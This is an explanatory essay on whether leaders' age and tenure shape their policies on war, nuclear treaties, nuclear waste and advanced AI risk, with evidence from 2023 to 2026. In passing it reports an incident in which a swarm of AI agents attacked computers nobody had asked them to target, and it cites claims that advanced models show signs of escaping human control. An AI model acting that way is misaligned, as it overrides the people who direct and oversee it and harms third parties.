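Researchers have studied age much more closely in relation to war, with contradictory results. In *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005) examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were more likely to start military disputes and to escalate them. The increase with age was largest in regimes between democracy and dictatorship and smaller in democracies. In personalist regimes, by contrast, older rulers were relatively less prone to conflict.

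Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2023), in *Leader age and international conflict*, found the opposite in democracies. They studied close national elections between candidates of very different ages and found that countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate had barely won. In *Book Talk*, an interview that predates the article, Trager (2021) said the younger leaders were twice as likely to be involved in conflict.

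Voters' preferences may explain much of the disagreement, if voters favor an experienced leader when war looks likely. Suppose half of all elections take place in dangerous times and half in calm times, and the older candidate wins 80 percent of the dangerous-time elections but 20 percent of the calm-time ones. Suppose too that younger leaders are twice as likely as older ones to fight in both dangerous and calm times.

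| | Older leader | Younger leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of conflict in dangerous times | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of conflict in calm times | 2% | 4% |
| Share of these leaders elected in dangerous times | 80% | 20% |
| Overall chance of conflict | 16.4% | 11.2% |

A researcher who saw only the last row would conclude that age makes leaders more warlike. Comparing close elections avoids this mistake as long as narrow wins by older and younger candidates are equally likely to happen in dangerous times.

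Trager illustrates the problem with Winston Churchill, whom the British wanted as leader during the war and replaced with a younger man after it. The example is imperfect because Churchill, who became prime minister in 1940 at 65, was himself younger than his predecessor, Neville Chamberlain, who was 71.

The studies also measure different things. Horowitz and his co-authors counted disputes that a leader started or escalated. The other study measured engagement in conflict, which can include being attacked, and a rival government might choose to test a young and unfamiliar leader. The earlier study uses leaders' actual ages, while the later one uses whether they were older than their opponents. The 100,000 pairs of states also contain far fewer than 100,000 leaders, since each leader appears in many pairs.

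Differences between political systems can't be the whole explanation, because Horowitz and colleagues found that conflict increased with age among democratic leaders too. For democracies, the close elections are better evidence of what happens when voters choose the younger candidate than of the effect of age itself, for the reasons Marshall gives.

An earlier study of close presidential elections, *Is There a War Party?* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2019), found that countries became much more likely to start military disputes after a challenger party won, especially in the new leader's first year. Electing right-wing candidates also made states more aggressive. If younger candidates more often come from challenger parties, some of the apparent effect of youth may come from a change of party. *The Experiences That Matter I* (2015), a chapter of the book *Why Leaders Fight*, reports that leaders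 who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most prone to conflict. It found no relationship between leaders' education and conflict, which makes the link between education and nuclear weapons a little more surprising.

We can't infer much about time horizons from either finding about age. A war takes lives and money now and may bring territory or security later, so a leader with decades to live could have more reason to fight, but also more reason to avoid war, having more years of peace to lose. Bertoli and colleagues cite research in biology and psychology that finds aggression declines through adult life, particularly in men, which would make young leaders fight more whether or not they thought about the future. Baturo and Elkink (2021) also point out that much of this field uses age as a proxy for experience.

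The reversal in personalist regimes is the result that most strongly suggests time horizons matter. As these rulers age, they have less time left in power as well as less time left to live. If they start wars partly for gains that take years to arrive, war should appeal to them less as they get older. But the same pattern would appear if rulers simply became less aggressive with age, and that change would show more clearly where nobody can restrain them.

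### Waiting for a dictator to die

A ruler's remaining years also affect what other people do. In *Elderhood and compliance*, Magni Berton and Panel studied 149 countries between 1946 and 2001 and found that civil war was less likely under older dictators, but that a leader's age made no difference in democracies. They argue that an opposition that expects the dictator to die soon would rather wait than fight, much as an opposition party waits for the next election.

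Suppose a revolt has an even chance of success, and the opposition expects to take over when the dictator dies. With an annual discount factor of 0.97, power in five years is worth 86 percent of power today, so waiting is better than an even chance now. Power in thirty years is worth only 40 percent, so the opposition revolts. Revolt becomes the better choice if the dictator has more than about 23 years left. A known heir would weaken the argument, because the opposition would gain little from the dictator's death.

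This is some of the more direct evidence that expected lifespan matters in politics, but it concerns the time horizon of the dictator's opponents. It also makes old rulers' policies harder to interpret. If an old dictator's country is more peaceful because his enemies are waiting for him to die, it may build more clinics and buy fewer weapons even if he plans no further ahead than before.

### Arms control at the end of a term

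Presidents near the end of their time in office might sign arms control agreements to secure a place in history, or because they no longer fear being called weak. No systematic study seems to have tested this, but the dates of the best-known nuclear treaties allow a rough check for the United States.

| Treaty | President and age at signing | Signed | Could face another election? |
|---|---|---|---|
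| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy, 46 | August 1963 | Yes |
| Nonproliferation Treaty | Johnson, 59 | July 1968 | No, had withdrawn |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | Nixon, 59 | May 1972 | Yes |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Nixon, 61 | July 1974 | No |
| SALT II | Carter, 54 | June 1979 | Yes |
| INF Treaty | Reagan, 76 | December 1987 | No |
| START I | George H. W. Bush, 67 | July 1991 | Yes |
| START II | George H. W. Bush, 68 | January 1993 | No, had just lost |
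| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton, 50 | September 1996 | Yes |
| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush, 55 | May 2002 | Yes |
| New START | Obama, 48 | April 2010 | Yes |

Presidents who had no election ahead of them signed four of the eleven treaties, or 36 percent. Such presidents were in office for about a third of the time between the first signing and the last, so the treaties do not cluster late in presidencies. Eleven is a small sample, and including minor agreements might change the result. Treaties also take years to negotiate, so some would be signed late in a presidency even if no president cared about a legacy.

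The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, best fits the idea of a president free to act in his last years. Ronald Reagan was 76 and in his second term when he signed it. But three Soviet leaders had died between November 1982 and March 1985, and Reagan found a willing partner only after Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985, aged 54.

Signing a treaty is also easier for a president than getting it into force, which may depend on the Senate and on other countries. SALT II, START II and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty never took effect. Presidents who still hoped for re-election signed two of the three, so they too were willing to sign agreements that might never take effect.

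### Waste that outlasts every leader

Spent nuclear fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years, so no leader will live to see whether a repository works. At an ordinary annual discount factor of 0.97, a benefit 300 years away is worth about 0.01% of what it would be worth today. If presidents care only about their own lifetimes, one with forty years to live and one with ten should be equally uninterested in a repository.

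Finland and the United States began planning permanent repositories for nuclear waste at almost the same time. In 1983 the Finnish government set a timetable for choosing a site by 2000 and opening the repository in 2020. The council of Eurajoki, a municipality that already had a nuclear power station, voted 20 to 7 in January 2000 to host it, and parliament approved the project in 2001 by 159 votes to 3. The government licensed construction in 2015. Finland had ten prime ministers between the timetable and the license, and none of them abandoned the plan, though the opening date slipped by several years.

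Reagan signed the American law in January 1983. It required the federal government to compare several sites and to start taking the waste in 1998. In 1987, Congress limited the study to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations. Nevada's governor vetoed the choice in 2002, and Congress overrode him. Barack Obama's administration moved to cancel the project while Harry Reid, a senator from Nevada, was Senate majority leader. The government has paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect the waste.

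Finnish municipalities have an absolute veto over a nuclear waste site, so planners needed a place that would agree. In Jacobs's account of pensions, American politicians were in a similar position. They could not push the cost of Social Security onto anyone else, so they shared it. With nuclear waste, they had the easier option of imposing it on a small state, until Nevada gained enough power to stop them. Finland also has far less waste and a population used to living beside reactors, so the veto may not be the only reason for its success.

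The American electoral calendar also had a visible effect. Donald Trump requested money to revive Yucca Mountain in his first three budgets. In February 2020, nine months before an election in which he hoped to win Nevada, he dropped the request.

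## Whether advanced AI risk falls within leaders' horizons

A prime minister who expects to govern for four more years has a selfish reason to neglect a disaster forty years away, but not a disaster that could happen next spring. The argument about time horizons therefore applies to advanced AI only if leaders expect the harm to come after they leave office. Nuclear waste clearly meets this condition, but AI may not, because well-informed people disagree by decades about when very capable systems will arrive. Even if they agreed on that date, they would not know when any harm would follow.

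### Dates for capability and dates for harm

Some of the later dates come from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The panel forecast when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

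The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 percent chance of agreement by 2039 and a 25 percent chance of agreement in 2065 or later. Without that assumption, the chance of agreement by 2039 is roughly 20 percent.

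AI may be advancing faster than the panel expected. The survey also asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

AI companies talk about much earlier dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the panel, found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March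 2028. In January, Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reported that Dario Amodei thought world-transforming AI could be two years away.

The companies' dates are aims rather than forecasts, and companies that raise money on the promise of rapid progress have reason to name early ones. But the companies and the panel may both be right, because they are describing different milestones. An AI could do AI research in 2028 and still be worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer, although automated research might then speed up progress on other abilities.

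None of these dates is a forecast of when AI will harm anyone. An AI could break into computers without being able to outperform tax lawyers, so serious harm could come well before 2050. It might also never come. Of the panel's experts, 57.5 percent expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

Amodei (2026) has come closer than most to giving a date for harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

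In November, Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI improving itself, and slower development overall. These proposals make most sense if the danger is close. But he also thinks good choices can make the risks very small, so his date marks when serious harm becomes possible, not when he expects it.

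If his dates are right, almost every leader now in power should count AI among the problems of the current term. If the panel's dates are right, much depends on whether the relevant horizon is a leader's lifetime or time in office. The average leader in the study of OECD countries was 55, and a leader who is 55 today will be 79 in 2050, quite possibly alive but almost certainly out of office.

### The chance that harm comes in office

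Suppose that harm from AI has the same probability, h, of happening each year until it happens, and that a leader has a chance p of staying in office from one year to the next. The harm comes in the leader's first year with probability h. It comes in the second year if it did not come in the first, the leader stayed, and it then happens, which has probability (1 − h)p × h. Adding up all the years gives

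chance that harm comes in office = h / (1 − (1 − h)p)

The table applies this to the insecure and secure leaders from the laboratory example. The values of h are assumptions, not estimates of the real risk.

| Yearly chance of harm | Insecure leader (p = 0.75) | Secure leader (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% |
| 30% | 63% | 90% |

When the yearly risk is 1 percent, the secure leader is more than four times as likely as the insecure one to be in power when the harm comes. At 30 percent, the ratio falls to about 1.4. Suppose each leader would pay for a precaution if their chance of facing the harm in office were above 10 percent. Only the secure leader would pay at a yearly risk of 1 percent, but both would at 5 percent. If the precaution were more expensive and worth buying only when that chance was above 40 percent, only the secure leader would pay at a yearly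 risk of 5 percent, but both would at 30 percent.

A leader's beliefs about the risk can matter as much as tenure. An insecure leader who thinks the yearly risk is 5 percent has about as much reason to act as a secure leader who thinks it is 1 percent. If a government neglects AI risk even though its leader believes disaster could come within a year or two, pressure from voters, rivalry with other countries or a lack of good options is a more likely explanation than a short horizon.

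The formula assumes that the danger has already started. If it starts in 2050 instead, the secure leader has a 29 percent chance of still being in power, and the insecure leader has about a 0.1 percent chance. Most democratic leaders would have left office long before then, whatever their prospects today.

A nearer danger also leaves less time to prepare. If the yearly risk is 30 percent and a new law takes two years to have any effect, the harm has a 51 percent chance of happening first. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, that chance is about 2 percent. The leaders with the strongest motive to act may therefore have the fewest useful options, unless an earlier government built an agency or passed a law they can use.

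### How far AI resembles climate change

Much of the evidence on leaders' horizons comes from environmental policy, so it matters whether AI poses the same kind of problem. AI moves faster than climate change, in which carbon emitted under one prime minister is still warming the planet many prime ministers later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that AI models took four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. He compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello to another tree. If he is right, slow government may be a bigger obstacle than leaders' indifference to the distant future.

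The danger from AI is harder to see than the danger from climate change. Scientists can measure warming, and voters can connect it with floods and heat waves they remember. AI incidents have mostly looked like technical faults, and Amodei expects people to dismiss the one that alarmed him. American voters rewarded relief after disasters but not preparation for them, which suggests leaders would gain little electorally by preparing for a risk that voters can't connect with a familiar disaster.

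The burden of restraint also falls on different people. A fuel tax reaches every driver, while a delay in training the next AI model first affects a few companies and their investors. That should make restraint easier to sell to voters, but it gives the companies a strong reason to resist. Even a company that wants to slow down is under pressure not to. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public, adopted a 14-day wait. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

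Rivalry between states is a problem for both climate change and AI. A country that produces 2 percent of the world's emissions can prevent at most 2 percent of the warming they cause, so it has reason to leave the effort to others. A country with leading AI companies could remove much more of the danger by acting alone, and it might be the first to suffer if its own systems went wrong. But it may fear that a rival will overtake it and use the lead against it. This fear is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause. He wants democratic countries to coordinate first, then seek agreement with China while keeping export controls on it.

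Not everyone responsible for security thinks the AI race is worth the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of 111 national security experts, including former US under secretaries and retired senior officers (sample size from Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. Retired respondents also no longer have to answer for losing the race.

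Short horizons are a natural explanation for weak climate policy because fossil fuels bring early benefits and late harm. AI's benefits may also come early, since Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. But if the danger comes just as early, a leader's tenure may hardly affect the choice. Suppose rapid progress brings a leader a gain worth 1 each year, along with a 5 percent yearly risk of a loss worth 30. The expected loss is 1.5 a year, so secure and insecure leaders would both do better to slow down, because extra years in office multiply the gains and the risks equally. Tenure matters if the gains come well before the danger, or if a secure leader has more to lose because a disaster would end a longer career.

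### Whether older people should want AI sooner

The simplest lifespan argument implies that old leaders will be indifferent to climate change. For AI, it may imply that they will oppose restraint, because they could die before the medical benefits arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging.

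His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the success of rejuvenation. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the limit would be 33 percent.

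Launching later is usually also an option, however, and age matters more when it is. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and another year of safety work would reduce that to 18 percent. Someone who cares only about living to see a successful launch has an 80 percent chance of doing so if it happens now. After a year's wait, the chance is 82 percent multiplied by the person's chance of surviving the year. Waiting therefore raises the chance to 81.8 percent for a healthy young adult with a 0.2 percent risk of dying that year, but lowers it to 77.9 percent for someone with a 5 percent risk, which is typical at around age 80.

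Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch of advanced AI than young, comfortable people should. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, while selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

Bostrom's argument counts only people who already exist, so it leaves out the much greater loss that human extinction would be to a leader who gives weight to future generations. He also accepts that an old person may want to delay advanced AI for a grandchild's sake, but adds that young people may want to speed it up for their parents' sake. People of different ages may also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

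The prediction also depends on how much people discount the future. In Bostrom's model, if a successful launch would make life longer but no better, people who discount the future prefer to wait, because they value the near years they could lose more than the distant centuries they could gain. If life would also become much better, impatience can lead them to prefer an earlier launch. A short remaining life and a high discount rate both shorten a person's horizon, but they can lead to opposite choices.

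The conflict between generations may also be smaller than it appears. For many of the risks he considers, Bostrom favors reaching the necessary capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full use so researchers can study the actual system. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On the timelines they discuss, an 80-year-old and a 40-year-old might disagree about a couple of years, not decades. If existing AI can produce many of the cures, slowing development of the most advanced systems need not delay those cures much.

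There is little evidence that personal time horizons lead people to favor faster AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Amodei survived an early cancer, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei says he feels the urgency personally, yet he wants to slow down. These are only two cases, and no published study appears to have tested whether older leaders favor faster AI.

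### What policymakers say about catastrophic risk

Interviews with policymakers suggest that lack of time may matter as much as lack of foresight. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) conducted interviews in late 2019 and 2020 with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. They included civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people in companies and civil society groups.

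Most doubted that existing arrangements would work. A UN health security specialist said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several thought governments would prepare better only after a disaster, as the United States did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. An author of AI policy did not know what the response to a large international AI crisis would be.

The interviewees blamed institutional incentives more than leaders' character. An epidemiologist who had advised governments said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because politicians treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions. Others described international officials competing for budgets and responding to the daily news. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who have no time for anything but the next task. On this account, even a leader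 who cares deeply about 2050 might not have time to think about it.

They also thought that individuals could make a difference, often even when the leader wasn't interested. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take a catastrophic risk seriously, then helped change a few words in a directive. The change brought significant funding for ethics research, although the member neither understood nor cared much about the subject. Theories that explain national attention by the leader's traits do not easily account for this case.

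Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees through contacts and recommendations, and they don't claim that the group represents policymakers generally. The interviews also took place before chatbots made AI a familiar political subject. More important here, few of the interviewees were elected politicians, and the study did not compare them by age or expected time in office. Their comparison with climate policy is still useful. Senior officials have long accepted climate science without acting decisively, so persuading leaders that AI is dangerous may not be enough to make them act.

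Many politicians still had much to learn about AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov conducted, found that 44 percent of British members of parliament felt optimistic about AI, but only about 23 percent felt that they understood what it would mean for citizens and society.

The campaign group ControlAI, which treats politicians' attention as the main bottleneck, has since tried to change this by briefing politicians individually. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers 140 first briefings in Britain, 42 percent of them with MPs and 35 percent with members of the House of Lords. By March 2026, the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, according to Andrea (2026) in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*. Its statement, which calls superintelligence a security threat and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems,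 had 125 British signatories in early May, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026).

Those signatures suggest that information can change what politicians are willing to say, since a briefing doesn't change their age or job security. But the politicians who agreed to a meeting may already have been worried, and signing a statement is much easier than passing a law. Britain's two chambers would allow a better test. Members of the Lords never face an election, so if fear of voters holds politicians back, they should be more willing to sign than members of the Commons after the same briefing. A fair comparison would also have to account for the Lords' higher average age.

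### What each explanation predicts

A study of leaders' horizons and AI would need to record when each leader expects the harm, since a young leader who expects it in 2060 and an old one who expects it next year differ in expected timing as well as age. Some doubt would remain, because a leader who wants rapid growth may find it convenient to believe that the danger is remote. The study would also need to separate speeches from budgets and laws, which require more commitment. The table gives each explanation's simplest predictions about national attention to AI risk.

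| Explanation | Where attention should be greatest | If leaders start to expect harm within a few years | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons | Under leaders who are secure in office or, in the lifespan version, young | Insecure leaders do nearly as much as secure ones, but old leaders may still resist slowing AI down | Secure and insecure leaders act alike even when they expect the harm decades from now |
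| Elections | Where voters are worried, with popular measures before elections | Little change until voters notice the danger, perhaps after an incident | Governments impose costly and unpopular restraint just before an election |
| Beliefs | Under leaders who think serious harm is likely, whatever their age or tenure | A sharp rise, even among leaders close to departure | Leaders with the same view of the risk act differently depending on tenure or the electoral calendar |
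| Institutions | Where expert agencies have staff, money and legal powers | A rise mainly where agencies can act quickly and rival states can reach agreements | A new leader reverses policy while agencies, laws and foreign rivalry stay the same |

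## How governments have responded to AI risk under different leaders

Joe Biden was 80 when he signed an executive order on AI risk in October 2023, and Donald Trump was 78 when he revoked it in January 2025. The order had required companies training the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. The two presidents had similar life expectancies and dealt with much the same companies. Trump had four years in office ahead of him, while Biden had been a year away from an election he might lose. If longer expected time in office made presidents more careful about AI risk, Trump should have been the more careful of the two.

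The table covers leaders of several major AI states between 2023 and late 2026. Each leader's age and remaining time are as of the date listed with the age.

| Leader | Age | Time ahead in office | Could stand again? | Main actions on advanced AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, US | 80 (October 2023) | Election in a year | Yes | Required reports on safety tests |
| Rishi Sunak, UK | 43 (November 2023) | Election due by January 2025 | Yes | Hosted the Bletchley summit and set up a safety institute |
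| Donald Trump, US | 78 (January 2025) | Four years | No | Revoked Biden's order, later set up voluntary testing |
| Emmanuel Macron, France | 47 (February 2025) | 27 months | Not for the next term | Hosted a summit focused on investment |
| Keir Starmer, UK | 62 (February 2025) | Up to four and a half years | Yes | Delayed an AI bill and renamed the institute |
| Narendra Modi, India | 75 (February 2026) | About three years | Yes | Issued voluntary guidelines and hosted a summit |
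| Xi Jinping, China | 73 (November 2026) | No fixed end | Yes | Called for human control of AI as his government planned a law |

The youngest and the oldest leader in the table took the most notable steps of 2023, and neither was secure in office. Sunak's party was about 20 points behind in the polls. Starmer, who succeeded him with a majority of more than 150 seats, did less, which is the reverse of what the time-horizons explanation predicts. But Sunak's measures were easy to take, even for a prime minister who expects to lose. He hosted a summit, put £100 million into a taskforce that became the safety institute, and said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

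The year is a better predictor of these leaders' actions than their age or security in office. In 2023 most of them were talking about the dangers of AI, but by 2025 most were talking about growth.

### The retreat from safety after 2023

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries agreed that the most advanced AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Two days before the summit opened, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had endorsed a code of conduct for AI companies. It recommended testing models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves.

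*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how quickly governments moved away from AI safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that discussed AI ethics, and the American vice president, JD Vance, criticized "hand-wringing about safety". Both countries then removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The G7's June 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word, and focused mainly on concerns about power grids and people missing out on the technology.

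The G7 leaders who issued that statement ranged in age from 47 to 79. Some had just taken office, and others could not stand for re-election. Macron and Italy's Giorgia Meloni endorsed both the cautious code of 2023 and the optimistic statement of 2025. A joint statement can hide disagreement, and Kraus suggests that other leaders may have avoided subjects that would annoy Trump.

France changed its position before Trump was elected, so he cannot be the whole explanation. Kraus also points to competition with China, lobbying by AI companies and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. More capable models therefore don't always make governments more cautious. ChatGPT alarmed many politicians in early 2023, but two years of further progress made them more eager for their countries to have their own AI companies.

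The next summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026, was mainly about access and economic development. G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies in June 2026, which shows that they were paying attention to AI, though not necessarily to its dangers.

Some of the institutes set up in 2023 survived under new names. They still test models for dangerous abilities, and several work together. Biden's successor was able to revoke his executive order in a day because presidents can revoke their predecessors' orders, but the American institute kept operating even though the new president did not much like its original purpose. This gives some support to the institutional explanation.

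### When the same leader changes course

A leader's age and the time left before a term limit each change in only one direction, so neither can easily explain why the same person takes AI risk seriously, then dismisses it, then takes it seriously again. Changes of course under one leader are therefore a better test of whether time horizons matter than comparisons between leaders.

France under Macron is the clearest early case of a government reversing its position on AI rules while its leader's time horizon barely changed. In 2022, France proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. About 18 months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and argued that companies should regulate themselves. Macron was 44 when France made the proposal and 45 when it opposed the rules, and he was in his last permitted term both times.

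France now had an AI company to protect, Mistral, which had raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been Macron's minister for digital affairs, and Kraus reports his warning that the AI Act "could kill Mistral". A longer time in office would not obviously have made Macron less interested in the company's future.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, alluded to the risk of human extinction from AI in a speech in September 2023. In early 2025, soon after she began a second five-year term, the Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Her Commission did less about AI when she was more secure in office, although the proposal dealt mostly with everyday harms.

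Her speech had already attracted criticism. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, objects that people who worry about extinction give the distant future as much weight as the present. It argues that policymakers should discount a harm that may never happen and consider how AI could help with other threats, such as pandemics.

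The objection to a zero discount rate is weaker if the danger is close. At the discount factor of 0.97 used for the laboratories, a harm in 2030 loses only about a sixth of its weight for someone deciding in 2024. CEPS placed hostile superintelligence in "the very far future", but less than three years later the American and Chinese presidents were discussing superintelligence at their summits.

### Trump and superintelligence

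Trump has changed his position more often than the others. Smith (2025) writes in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* that Trump barely mentioned AI in the 2024 campaign. In an interview that year, Trump worried that a fake video could start a nuclear war and said, "We have to be very careful with it." He also said that the United States had to lead China in AI.

In office, he mostly acted on the second belief. Besides revoking Biden's order, he signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025 (CAIS, *AI Safety Newsletter #67*). But in 2026 he also signed an order on testing the most advanced models and giving the government early access to them. The arrangement is voluntary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

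Advisers seem to have influenced which orders Trump signed. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #170* that David Sacks and others intervened to stop an AI order that Trump was about to issue, and that the White House postponed it indefinitely. Trump's age and tenure had not changed, so they do not by themselves explain the reversal.

His statements in the autumn of 2026 are the best-documented change. On September 24, Xi visited the White House and urged that AI remain under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The two presidents nevertheless agreed to set up a channel to discuss AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

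Two days after the visit began, Trump told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera article, reports that he also compared fears about AI to the "hoaxes" of climate change and Russian interference. He rejected working with China, saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot."

On September 29, Trump had lunch with the heads of several AI companies and announced that they had all signed an accord. The accord includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He endorsed this mild precaution in the same week that he dismissed the danger as a hoax.

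Trump's position shifted further in November. On November 6, he was still "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). At talks with Xi in Shenzhen later that month, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). On November 20, the day after meeting Xi, he announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He also said of superintelligence, "It may be too super" (both remarks in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

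Trump was 80 and unable to run again both when he ruled out brakes on AI and when he later announced guardrails. He had 847 days left in office on the first date and 792 on the second. That 55-day difference seems unlikely to explain his change of position.

Between the two statements, Trump's party lost its majority in the congressional elections of November 3. But three days after the vote he declared himself fully in favor of superintelligence, so the defeat does not seem to have changed his mind. The warnings of the summer and early autumn do not fit the timing well either. In July, according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Clark, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to help pace AI progress. In September, Amodei and other company heads called for a slowdown, and Trump at first mocked the idea.

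Rivalry with China best fits the timing of Trump's change of course. A limit that binds both countries removes the fear of being overtaken, so if Trump came to believe in Shenzhen that Xi would accept such limits, he had a reason to change course overnight. But this doesn't easily explain why he rejected cooperation two days after meeting Xi in September. Concern for his legacy has the same problem, since an 80-year-old president who wants a historic agreement should have wanted it in September too.

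His remark may also mean little. At the same news conference, he defended data centers and threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build them abroad (Rosenberg, 2026, *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result, saying the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's account of the meeting is short and adds few details.

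Biden had reached a narrower agreement with Xi in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He was 81, his party had just lost the election, and he had 65 days left in office. A very short time horizon evidently doesn't prevent this kind of agreement. The agreement also required him to give up almost nothing, since neither country had announced any plan to let AI control its nuclear weapons.

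### China's warning

Xi comes closest to what the time-horizons explanation predicts. He has faced no presidential term limit since 2018 and has no visible rival, and he called for human control of AI at both of his autumn meetings with Trump.

Xi Jinping's government has changed course on AI legislation even as he has grown older and no less secure in power. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. On November 3, 2026, the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to a report that month by the news site ifeng.

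Two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", or very rapid improvement, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

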